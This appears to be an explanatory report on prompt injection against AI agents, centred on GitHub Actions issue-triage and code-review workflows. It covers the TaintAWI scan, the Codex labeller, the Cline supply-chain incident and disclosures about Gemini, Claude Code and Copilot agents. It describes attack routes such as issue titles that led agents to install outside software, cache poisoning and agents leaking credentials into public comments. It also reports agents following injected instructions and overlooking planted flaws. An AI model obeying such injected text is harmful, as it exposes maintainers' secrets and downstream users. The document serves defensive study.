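# Prompt injection exposure of AI agents according to how much input an outside party controls

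## How outside text reaches an AI agent and what makes it dangerous

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software tools, so it can open files, search, send messages and change records as well as write replies. Much of what agents read comes from outside parties, meaning anyone who can put text before the agent but has no authority to instruct it. This text might be a bug report, a customer's complaint, a job applicant's résumé or an unexpected email. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that gets the model to follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. An agent's exposure depends partly on the model and partly on the deployment, such as who can write to the agent and what it is allowed to do.

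### One stream of text

An agent works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a request from the user. It may fetch passages from a document store, and it may reason about a plan. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, where it helps determine the next call. The loop can repeat many times for a single request, and the input grows each time.

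Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents as partly trusted. Retrieved documents fall in between because most researchers treat document stores as safe, while some assume an attacker can write to them. But all of these inputs end up in the same context, the running text the model works from.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives notation for the simplest case. The application appends data *x* to an instruction *s* and sends the combined string, *s* ⊕ *x*, to the model *f*, which returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*). In the paper's example, a hiring manager's software asks whether an applicant has at least three years of experience with a particular programming library, then appends the résumé. The manager controls *s*, and the applicant wrote *x*.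 If the résumé contains a sentence addressed to the model, the model receives that sentence and the manager's question as plain English in a single string.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a value typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers largely solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the value separately so that the database never interprets the value as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the software developer Simon Willison hoped that model providers would offer something equivalent, with one slot for instructions and others for data. By April 2023 he had concluded that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber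 Security Centre, explains why. A database engine handles commands and values in inherently different ways, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far.

Developers divide a modern model's input with role tags, which label each stretch as system prompt, user message, tool result or the model's own reasoning. The tags are supposed to determine how much authority each stretch carries. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags have that effect inside the model. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. The probes classified passages of the model's reasoning as reasoning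 with 85% probability under the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the probes still gave those passages an 85% probability of being reasoning and only a 2% probability of being user text, the correct answer according to the tags.

That was one conversation on one small open model, but Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage also outweighed its label in other models. This tendency affects behaviour too. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

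Training can make the labels more effective. OpenAI reports that models trained to rank instructions by trust level better resist injections in tool results. The protection is still partial, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches the common conclusion that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The ordinary software around the model is therefore the dependable place to keep provenance, the record of who wrote a piece of input and which channel it arrived through. That software can record which web page or mailbox a passage came from, if its developers build it to do so.

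### Direct and indirect injection

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of the model GPT-3 failing to translate a text because the text contained a different instruction. Willison (2025) credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term four months before that proposal.

In those first examples, the attacker was the user. This is direct injection, in which the user types the injected text, usually to get around the operator's rules. One example is a customer who persuades a support chatbot to disclose confidential pricing methods. The customer is a legitimate user who may ask about an order or a refund, but has no authority to lift the operator's restrictions and so counts as an outside party with respect to them.

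In indirect injection, the attacker places the text in content that the system reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when most work on the subject assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. They pointed out that once an application retrieves web pages or opens email, a stranger with no access to the application can influence what it does for other people. They also distinguished passive delivery, where the text sits on a page until a search retrieves it, from active delivery, where the attacker chooses when to send it, for instance by emailing a mailbox that an assistant processes.

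Greshake and colleagues note that a user may copy a paragraph from a stranger's website and paste it into a chat. The text then arrives through the user's channel even though someone else wrote it, so a record of provenance needs to include both the channel and the author.

Sources also differ in what they call prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for instructions from a third party, neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection. A count of incidents using that definition would leave out the customer with the pricing question.

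### Two definitions of injection

A deeper disagreement is over what makes an instruction an injection. The broad definition counts any instruction that arrives in data. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) attribute this definition to Liu and colleagues and object that it ignores who wrote the instruction and what the user had asked for. The attribution is a little unfair, because Liu and colleagues' formal wording requires the attacker to modify the data so that the application carries out the attacker's task instead of the intended one. But the objection does apply to filters that flag every instruction in incoming text, since they in effect use the broad definition.

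Siu and colleagues use a test of authority to define indirect injection. An action results from indirect injection when the instruction behind it came at least partly from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's objective. In their notation, some source *s* ∉ *S*<sub>auth</sub> and *H*<sub>a</sub> = 0, where the function *H*<sub>a</sub> returns 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute *H*<sub>a</sub> perfectly or trace with certainty which sentence caused an action. The paper treats both as ideal specifications that real defences approximate.

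The broad and contextual definitions can classify the same instruction differently. For example, a user might ask a cooking assistant to follow a recipe on an unauthenticated website, where one line gives an oven temperature of 350°F. Under the broad definition, that line is an injection because it is an instruction inside data. Under the contextual definition, it is harmless because the user wanted the assistant to bake at that temperature. If the line were instead an instruction to send private records to a stranger, it would be an injection under both definitions.

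The contextual definition also has a problem with another of the paper's examples, in which text on the recipe page tells the assistant which of the user's payment cards to charge for the ingredients. Siu and colleagues treat this as a violation because only the user should choose the card. Yet paying for the ingredients serves the user's objective, so *H*<sub>a</sub> = 1 and the formula for injection does not apply. The card choice also meets the source authorisation condition in their general formula for a secure action, because that condition allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the objective.

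This is more than an algebraic error, because many agents only make small judgements about outside text. Suppose someone writes in a bug report that it deserves the label "urgent", and the agent sorting the reports applies that label. The agent's task was to label reports, so whether the action served the objective depends on whether the objective was to apply some label or to apply the one the operator would have chosen. It seems better to ask whether anyone with authority approved the instruction. The user who asked for the recipe approved its oven temperature but not a choice of card.

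### The confused deputy

An injection that only spoils a translation is a nuisance, but it becomes serious when the agent can do things that the author of the text cannot. Computer security has called this the confused deputy problem since 1988. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a company that rented out computer time and kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs, in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the company lost its billing information.

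The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to the directory, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. He proposed giving the program a capability, an object that both identifies a particular file and authorises writing to it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which they did not have.

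An agent that reads a stranger's message while holding its operator's credentials is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, except that the compiler could be rebuilt to keep its two authorities apart. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies because no such fix exists inside the model, and advises designers to limit the damage instead. On this view, the worst case to plan for is what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

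Privilege means what the agent may read, change or send, including the credentials it holds. David C cites an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista for the rule that, while a model is processing a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Privilege separation builds this rule into software by preventing the component that reads outside text from directly using the powerful permissions.

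### Triage agents, chatbots and automation

A triage agent sorts, labels or routes incoming items, such as customer tickets or the public bug reports and requests that software projects call issues. Outsiders write these items, and a new item commonly triggers the agent. The agent may only need to add a label or choose a colleague to handle the item, but it can do anything its credentials allow, and an operator may have given it far more access than the task requires.

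A chatbot reads messages from the person it is talking to, its operator's instructions and often help pages or account records. Some chatbots can only talk, while others can change a booking or pay a refund. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) suggests comparing the second kind to a human support worker, who acts for an employer but constantly deals with people who may be lying. Employers expect some lies to work, so they use ordinary software to cap the refunds one worker can grant.

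Automation agents act in other systems, often with nobody watching each run. One might read a log or a database record and then update an account. The outside text may be a single field in a large internal record, so it is easy to forget that an outsider wrote it.

The types overlap. A customer's message to a chatbot can become the body of a ticket, which a triage agent routes to an automation with access to accounts. Unless each system passes on where the text came from, the automation receives what looks like an internal ticket.

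### Five questions to ask of a deployment

The exposure of any such agent comes down to five questions:

1. Who can write to the agent?
2. What share of its input do they write?
3. Can they start a run?
4. What privileges does the agent hold?
5. Who sees the output, or acts on it?

OpenAI's security engineers use a coarser version, in which an attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The first three questions concern the source, and the last two concern the sink. An agent that reads text from anyone on the internet but can only choose among six labels gives an attacker an easy source but very little to use as a sink.

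An outsider who can start an agent's runs has an advantage because first attempts often fail. David C expects that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, which is easier for someone who can file another issue than for someone waiting for a web page to turn up in a search. An outsider who can read the agent's replies learns how each attempt went and may receive private data in them. The output can also do harm without any tool call. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, describe shopping and planning assistants steered by a seller's own product text, where the user does what the seller wanted by accepting the recommendation. They observe that permission to publish content is not authority to direct the agent that reads it.

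Share of input is the fraction of the text a model reads during a run that an outside party wrote, and it varies widely. If an agent reads a 300-word issue from an outsider and 60 words of operator instructions, the outsider's share is 300 of 360 words, or 83%. If an outsider wrote 100 words of a 10,000-word file, the share is 1%. The share also changes during a run. If the agent handling the issue then reads 5,000 words of the project's own code, the outsider's share falls from 83% to under 6%, although the whole issue is still in the input.

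Whether risk rises with the share of an agent's input that an outside party controls is an empirical question. It might, because the operator's instructions become a smaller part of what the model reads. But a small share could also be dangerous, since an injection can be a single sentence, which a human reviewer could easily miss in a 10,000-word file.

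## Issue labelling on GitHub: the Codex repository and 13,392 scanned workflows

Anyone with an account on the code-hosting site GitHub can open an issue on most public projects, and many projects now use a language model to sort incoming issues. Projects differ mainly in what they let the model, or the software behind it, do next.

### How an issue starts a run

GitHub Actions is GitHub's automation service. As GitHub describes it, the maintainers of a repository (a project's code and its history) write a workflow, a file that lists what should happen after a given event, such as a new issue, a comment or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The event starts one or more jobs, usually each on its own temporary machine, and each job works through a series of steps. A step runs either a script or an action, a reusable component that someone outside the project may have written. The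 workflow also receives a token, a credential that lets it act on the repository within limits the maintainers set, so a run has the project's authority even when a stranger's issue started it.

GitHub publishes a labelling workflow that doesn't use a model. When someone opens or reopens an issue, the workflow adds labels that the maintainer chose in advance. A stranger can trigger it but can't influence which labels it adds. If a model chooses the labels instead, the text of the stranger's issue can influence the choice.

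### The Codex labeller

OpenAI added an automatic issue labeller to openai/codex, the public repository for its coding agent Codex, on 2 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of the labeller as its main example. When someone opens an issue, the first job copies the title and body into a prompt alongside the maintainers' instructions and runs Codex, which replies with a list of labels. A second job adds those labels to the issue.

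In an April 2026 copy of the full file, OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, the instructions run to about 380 words and describe 24 labels. A 300-word issue would therefore make up about 44% of the prompt, not counting Codex's built-in instructions or any files it opens. The full file also contains safeguards that the simplified version leaves out. The first job's token can only read the repository, which is public anyway. The second job can write to issues, but it runs no model. Its script checks that the reply includes a list of labels and takes the issue number from GitHub's record of the event. A stranger who steered Codex could get the wrong labels onto their own issue, but this script would not relabel anyone else's.

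Codex can also run commands on the temporary machine. According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the action removes administrator rights before Codex starts, and the default sandbox blocks network access. Removing administrator rights is meant to protect the model's API key, which is probably the most valuable thing in that job.

### Steering the agent or the script after it

Wang and colleagues call this type of flaw Agentic Workflow Injection. Text from a GitHub user with few or no permissions enters an agent's input, then influences the agent or a later part of the workflow, which acts with the workflow's authority. They distinguish two paths:

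- **Prompt-to-Agent:** the outside text steers the agent's own tools, such as file editing or shell commands.
- **Prompt-to-Script:** the outside text steers the model's output, and a later script trusts that output.

In the Codex labeller, an issue could influence both what Codex does on its machine and which labels the second job applies.

Prompt-to-Script is easy to overlook because the model may have no tools. One of GitHub's official workflow templates had a model summarise each new issue and posted the summary as a comment. The script inserted the summary directly into the text of a shell command, so part of a summary could run as a command on a machine with a token that gave write access to issues. In late February 2026, GitHub changed the template to pass the summary as a separate value, the same fix as a parameterised query in a database, but a stranger can still influence the summary's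 content.

Google's official example for its Gemini action had a different weakness. It ran on a schedule, collected a batch of issues and asked Gemini to label them. A script then applied the labels to the issue numbers in Gemini's reply. The script checked the labels but not whether each number belonged to the batch, so text in one issue could change the labels on an unrelated issue or pull request. The Codex script avoids this by never asking the model which issue to change. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows that had adopted Google's example or a close variant.

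### How the scan worked

To find out how common such paths are, the researchers built TaintAWI, a program that examines workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and traces where that data can travel. The specification has three parts:

𝒯 = ⟨*Src*, *Snk*, *San*⟩

TaintAWI converts each workflow into a graph of how data and control move between its steps, then looks for an unblocked path from a source to a sink. Sources (*Src*) are values an outsider can write, such as an issue's title. Sinks (*Snk*) are places where the outsider's influence could take effect, such as an agent's prompt or a script that edits issues. Sanitizers (*San*) are checks that block the path.

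Ordinary taint analysis follows data as software copies it from place to place, but a model's reply need not copy anything from its prompt. Wang and colleagues added a rule to bridge that gap:

τ(*u*) = ⊤, *u* ∈ *Prompt*(*A*), *v* ∈ *Output*(*A*) → τ(*v*) = ⊤

Here τ(*u*) = ⊤ means that the value *u* is tainted. If tainted text enters the prompt of an AI action *A*, the rule treats every model-written output of *A* as tainted too. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, since the tainted text may not affect the output at all. But without it, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 confirmed cases, and none of the Prompt-to-Script ones.

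TaintAWI also needed a list of which inputs of each action become prompts and which outputs come from a model. The researchers used a language model to extract this information from the documentation of 1,033 actions. In a random sample of 100 records, the model's answers matched the researchers' on 95.9% of fields, and they checked the most widely used actions in full. They then gathered 13,392 workflows that used these actions from a collection covering 10,792 repositories.

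### What it found

TaintAWI flagged 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed each one by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 95.6% of those flagged and 3.7% of all those scanned. They assumed an attacker who could open issues, post comments and submit pull requests, but could not change workflow files, settings or secrets.

The outside text came from an issue's title or body in 86.5% of the 496 cases, from a pull request's title or description in 10.1%, from comments or reviews in 4.8%, and from branch names or commit messages in 3.6%. Prompt-to-Script paths appeared in 84.5% of cases and Prompt-to-Agent paths in 20.8%. Both sets of figures add up to more than 100% because some workflows fall into more than one category, including 26 with both kinds of path.

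Much of this pattern comes from GitHub's own *ai-inference* action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply. It was involved in 393 of the 496 cases. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a review of the most popular AI actions by the security company Wiz, lists this one as having no shell access and no ability to write files. Users of the action write scripts that act on the reply instead. Copying also inflated the count, since 93 of the 519 flagged workflows reused the old version of GitHub's summary template. The 84.5% figure therefore partly reflects the popularity of one action and one template, and is weaker evidence of what maintainers would design on their own.

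"Exploitable" also covers a wide range of harm, so 496 is not the number of projects a stranger could take over. In 78.8% of cases, the path led to an operation that changes something on GitHub, which could be anything from adding a label to editing the repository. Shell or tool execution appeared in 61.9%, but a script that only adds labels also runs in a shell. The researchers' list of vulnerabilities includes the Codex labeller as well as workflows where a stranger's text could become a command.

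The number of deployments has probably grown a lot since the scan. Wang and colleagues found 5,212 workflows using Anthropic's Claude Code action. By September 2026, a GitHub code search in *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) returned roughly 30,300 files that referred to the action. The searches used different methods, so the ratio is only a rough guide to growth.

### Who may start the run

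Before taking any checks into account, TaintAWI found 881 workflows with a path from outside text to a sink. Of these, 362 (41.1%) had an effective guard, meaning a check that kept low-privilege users from reaching the model. TaintAWI flagged the other 519. The reusable action supplied a guard in 335 workflows, while the workflow's author wrote one in only 56. Both counts include 29 workflows that had both kinds of guard.

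Only 21 of the 1,033 actions offer such a check, letting a workflow's author control who may call them. That total includes 301 actions that did not use a language model, but even if all 21 were among the 453 that accept a prompt, they would make up less than 5% of that group.

These few actions can protect so many workflows because two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code action and OpenAI's Codex action, are very popular. Both reject callers who lack write access to the repository, unless the maintainer changes the setting. The table lists the study's usage counts and confirmed cases, with percentages calculated from those two columns.

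| Action | Checks the caller by default | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Percentage |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Gemini | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

Projects use these actions for different jobs, so the default check cannot explain the whole difference. A workflow that summarises every new issue has to process strangers' text, whereas one that helps maintainers edit code may never receive any.

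An experiment by Isbarov and colleagues isolates the effect more clearly. They ran attacks against real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories that they owned. In one attack, text in the error output of a failing test led Claude to point an existing software release at unreviewed code. This worked in all five runs when the repository owner's account submitted the change. When an outside account submitted the same change from a fork (a separate copy of the repository), the agent never ran, because GitHub leaves out certain details for forks and this caused a condition in the workflow to fail.

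The same researchers tried nine attacks through pull requests, and all nine succeeded against undefended workflows. None succeeded after the researchers added a filter that admitted only trusted authors. The filter also blocked honest outsiders, and completed ordinary review tasks fell from five out of five to four.

A caller check restricts who can start a run, but not whose text the model reads. If a maintainer asks an agent to examine a stranger's issue, the check passes and the model reads the stranger's words. Isbarov and colleagues make the same point about manual approval, which blocks an attack only if the maintainer refuses the run. Requiring a maintainer to start each run still makes an attack harder, because the maintainer may notice something odd and the outsider can't retry at will.

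For an issue labeller, though, the check conflicts with the purpose of the tool, because strangers write many of the issues that need labels. OpenAI's workflow sets the list of permitted callers to everyone. A second trigger starts the labeller when someone adds a particular label, *codex-label*, to an issue. If the maintainers kept only this trigger, the same text would still enter the prompt and make up 44% of it, but only after someone with permission to add labels had selected the issue. Wang and colleagues count this sort of trusted label as an effective guard. However, a person would have to handle every issue first, which is much of the work the labeller was supposed to save.

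Anthropic's *Security* (2025) describes the option to admit callers without write access as risky and reserves it for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as issue labelling. That exception seems reasonable, since an agent that can only add labels has little authority to misuse. Such an agent can still cost the repository's owner money. OpenAI warns that a project open to everyone may receive unrelated issues from people trying to get free work out of Codex. In a test on pull requests, Isbarov and colleagues found that one oversized submission cost the owner $1.11 in model charges when Claude complied and $0.32 when it refused.

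Wiz found ways for outsiders to get past both Anthropic's and OpenAI's checks when maintainers had chosen to allow bots. OpenAI has since introduced a narrower setting.

In June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of rules that let administrators decide centrally who can start workflows and which events can trigger them. GitHub (2026) explained in its March roadmap that settings spread across separate workflow files are difficult to audit and easy to get wrong. Workflow authors in the TaintAWI study wrote few guards, which supports that view. Central rules will probably help code review agents more than public labellers, which have to let strangers trigger them to be useful.

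### From a possible path to a working attack

Workflow files can show whether outside text reaches a prompt, whether an outsider can start the run and whether a script will act on the result, but not how often a model will follow instructions in that text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some paths TaintAWI reports may be hard to exploit in practice, for example because a secret is missing or the workflow no longer runs successfully. Their manual review reduces this problem, but judging a path exploitable does not prove that an attack would work.

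Isbarov and colleagues ran live tests on Anthropic's published issue triage example, which anyone could start and which placed no restrictions on the agent's tools. They tried two attacks through the text of an issue, one to extract the workflow's token and one to list the owner's private repositories. Both failed in all five runs on each of three Claude models. The attempt to list private repositories succeeded in all five runs against a different workflow, which was built on the coding agent Cline and ran the small model GPT-4o mini. Because both the workflow and the model changed, the tests do not show which of them made the difference.

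Five failed attacks are also weak evidence of safety. By the researchers' calculation, they are consistent with a success rate as high as 43.4% per run. This uncertainty matters for an issue labeller because an attacker can keep opening issues.

TaintAWI also misses some paths. Wang and colleagues sampled 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and found 13 real vulnerabilities among them. The sample could not include paths that every scanner missed.

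One of the study's recommendations would create a path of this kind. Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to put only the issue number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. Their specification does not treat an issue number as outside text, so a scan would find no tainted path into the prompt, even though the model would still read everything the outsider wrote. The change may be worthwhile, because the text would arrive as a tool result and developers train some models to give tool results less authority. But it would not reduce the outsider's share of the input, and a clean scan could give the maintainer false confidence.

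A scan also cannot show whether anyone has used a path. Wang and colleagues cite at least one case, involving Cline, in which attackers did. Finding out how often outsiders try would require reading the issues themselves.

### How maintainers responded

Of the 496 vulnerabilities, 153 were publicly known but unfixed, and 343 were new. The researchers prioritized 187 of the new ones, in repositories that had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or a record of a successful workflow run. For 102 of these, they found no private way to report a security problem, so they asked the maintainers to provide one and withheld the details. They formally reported the other 85.

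They had received 26 responses when they wrote the paper. Maintainers had fixed 21 of the vulnerabilities and accepted three more as valid, which is good evidence that the manual review was right in those cases. Little can be inferred about the rest from the low response rate, since maintainers of small projects may not have read the reports.

The study lists the remaining two, Google's example and OpenAI's labeller, as acknowledged. Google revised its example in *Modernize example workflows for trust and security*, which replaced unsafe shell tools with built-in tools for listing, reading and searching files, and changed how the triage workflows return their results. Google now tells workflow authors to check whether their data comes from trusted collaborators or from untrusted sources such as GitHub issues, and to choose their security settings accordingly. Maintainers still need to update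 any workflows copied from an older example.

OpenAI may have had less reason to change its labeller, since a successful injection would probably let a stranger do little more than get some issues mislabelled and spend a small amount of OpenAI's computing budget.

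## Triage and review agents that held secrets: Cline and three other disclosures

In December 2025 the developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, set up a triage agent that gave outsiders far more to exploit than the issue labeller in OpenAI's repository, which gives them very little. Less than two months later, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which developers and build systems downloaded about 4,000 times.

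### How an issue could reach Cline's release process

On 21 December, Cline added the agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Code action to respond to new issues. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the maintainers had switched off the action's default check on who could trigger it, so anyone with a GitHub account could start a run by opening an issue. They had also allowed Claude to run shell commands, and the issue's title went directly into the prompt.

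The workflow's GitHub token could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code. The only other secret in the job was a key for Anthropic's models. A maintainer who reviewed only this file might have concluded that the worst outcome was a large bill for model use.

The danger came from a cache that the workflow shared with other workflows. GitHub Actions caches files so that jobs don't have to download the same components every time. Any workflow running on a repository's main branch can read from and write to that branch's cache, even if its workflow file never mentions caching. A job can't overwrite files already in the cache, but an attacker could make GitHub discard them and then store altered ones in their place.

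Cline's nightly release workflow took components from this cache and held the credentials for publishing Cline to two editor extension marketplaces and to npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Someone who controlled the triage job could therefore plant code in the cache and wait for the release workflow to run it with access to those credentials.

The nightly credentials could also publish ordinary releases, because the two marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher rather than to a particular extension, and Cline used one npm package for both kinds of release.

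### What Khan demonstrated

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness in late December and described it in *Clinejection* (2026). He tested it on a copy of Cline's repository with the workflow almost unchanged, opening issues whose titles led Claude to install software from a source he controlled. Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. The installation ran Khan's code immediately, before Claude could inspect it.

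Khan's attack succeeded, whereas those by Isbarov and colleagues on Anthropic's own triage example failed. Isbarov and colleagues asked Claude for private information, while Khan asked only for a routine-looking installation. The models and workflows also differed, but a model that refuses to reveal a secret may still take a harmless-looking step that exposes one.

Khan's test covered only the first stage. He worked out the later stages from Cline's public workflow files and from earlier disclosures in which he had used the same caching technique, and he doesn't report running those stages against Cline.

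Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. The company later told him that its response time had been unacceptable.

### What an attacker did

By then, someone else had attacked the real repository. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the events from a public archive of GitHub activity. On 28 January, twelve days before Khan published, an unknown account copied Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later it opened an issue whose title contained an injection closely resembling Khan's. Khan's test repository had been public, and Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the technique there.

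Cline's nightly releases failed between 31 January and 3 February, and Khan recognised the failures as a trace of his own published caching tool. On 10 February, an anonymous correspondent told him they had working Cline credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials.

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the exposed token did not appear there and still worked. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline had told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the token could publish directly to npm without that approval.

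The program was identical to the previous version. The only addition was an installation step that put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes, partly because it came from a user account instead of Cline's automated pipeline. Likhith also gives the figure of roughly 4,000 downloads, which includes downloads by automated systems. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m., marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later and revoked the right token.

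Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an unknown actor exploiting the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. That date is misleading because the triage workflow no longer existed on 17 February. The token had almost certainly leaked earlier, most likely through the January issue. The evidence for this is strong, but it is circumstantial because the attacker deleted the code that the issue pointed to and no published log shows the token leaving Cline's systems.

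The official advisory rated the incident as low severity. Cline considers OpenClaw harmless, while Likhith calls it an exceptionally valuable foothold for an attacker because it runs in the background with broad access to the machine. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point. The low rating reflects what this attacker chose to install, so it is a poor guide to Cline's exposure. Snyk points out that a more ambitious attacker could have altered the editor extension, which had more than five million installations. Cline's audit found no unauthorised releases of the extension.

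Cline has removed its triage agents and says any replacement will have read-only access and no shell. Its release workflows no longer use the cache, and its npm releases no longer depend on a long-lived token. Cline considers giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted text "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

### Three other disclosures

Cline's configuration was unusually open, but researchers found related weaknesses in workflows and tools from the AI vendors themselves.

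The security company Aikido had described the general pattern 17 days before Cline added its agent. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) examined the triage workflow in the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Gemini received the text of each issue, tools for editing and commenting on issues, and access to three credentials. Aikido tested a private copy with dummy credentials, and an injected instruction led Gemini to write two of them into the issue text. On the real repository, anyone could have read them. The agent's permission to edit issues was enough to publish a secret, so it did not need an unrestricted shell. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

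Daelman also reports that when maintainers let anyone trigger the Claude Code action, an attacker can almost always extract a privileged token. This held even when Claude fetched the issue with its own tools instead of receiving it in the prompt. Daelman gives no counts, but the finding is a reason to doubt that passing the agent only an issue number offers much protection.

In April 2026, Guan, in *Comment and Control*, described attacks on three agents, two of them tested together with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University:

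- **Claude Code Security Review**, Anthropic's tool for checking pull requests, followed an instruction in a pull request's title and included credentials in its published review.
- **Gemini CLI Action** posted its own API key as a public comment after reading an issue and a series of comments on it.
- **GitHub Copilot's coding agent** put four credentials into a pull request. GitHub had surrounded this agent with a filter that removes credentials from its shell, a scanner that looks for secrets in its changes and a firewall, but the attack got past all three.

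The Copilot agent was also the only one of the three that a stranger couldn't start, because someone on the project had to assign the issue to Copilot first. Human approval is a weak safeguard when the agent reads text that the person doesn't see. Here, the instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub's normal page does not display, so the person assigning it would have seen only a harmless request.

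Microsoft began the investigation it published in June 2026 after noticing injection attempts by outsiders in public repositories that used several vendors' agents. In one case, an issue led an agent to propose adding malicious code to a documentation page. The code would have stolen visitors' login sessions if a maintainer had accepted the change. This happened in a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test what would work. The case is evidence of real attempts, but not of harm to the original project.

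Microsoft then looked for weaknesses in the Claude Code action. When a maintainer lets outsiders start runs, the action isolates Claude's shell commands and removes credentials from their environment, but Claude's file-reading tool ran outside that isolation and could read the key for Anthropic's models. In a test repository, an injection led Claude to read the key and reveal it in a form that GitHub's secret scanner did not recognise. Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April, and Anthropic closed it on 5 May.

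The table compares the agents on four of the five questions about exposure.

| Agent | What the outsider wrote | Who could start a run | What was within reach | How data could get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline triage (Khan) | Issue | Anyone | Shell, model key, shared cache and, through it, release credentials | Code running on the machine |
| Gemini CLI triage (Daelman) | Issue | Anyone | Model key, cloud token, GitHub token | Edited issue |
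| Claude Code Security Review (Guan) | Pull request | Anyone, if the project gave outsiders' runs access to secrets | Shell, model key, GitHub token | Public review, run log |
| Gemini CLI Action (Guan) | Issue and comments | Anyone | Model key | Public comment |
| Copilot agent (Guan) | Issue | Someone on the project | Shell, four credentials | Pull request |
| Claude Code action (Microsoft) | Issue, pull request or comment | Anyone, if the maintainer allowed it | File reader, model key | Comment, log or web request, depending on the settings |

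In five of the six rows, a stranger could both write the text and start the run, at least under some settings. The agent had access to credentials in all six, usually because it needed a key to call its model and a token to post its answer.

None of the reports measures what share of the agent's input came from the outsider. In the attacks on Cline and Claude Code Security Review, the injection fit in a title. But whoever submits a pull request also writes the code under review, so an outsider might have written most of what the security reviewer read, even when the instruction was a single line. These cases can't show whether a larger share would have made the attacks easier.

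### The same instruction through two channels

Isbarov and colleagues used GitInject, their testing framework, to try eleven attacks on five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow. Of the 23 combinations they tried, 15 succeeded, including at least one high-severity attack on each provider's agent. Attempts to steal credentials succeeded in five of ten combinations, and attempts to make a reviewer overlook a planted flaw succeeded in five of six.

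The most informative experiment delivered the same instruction through different channels. Coding agents look in a repository for a file that normally tells them how the maintainers want things done. When an agent reviews a pull request, the workflow may load the pull request's version of that file, which a stranger could have written. The agent then receives the stranger's text as if it came from the maintainers.

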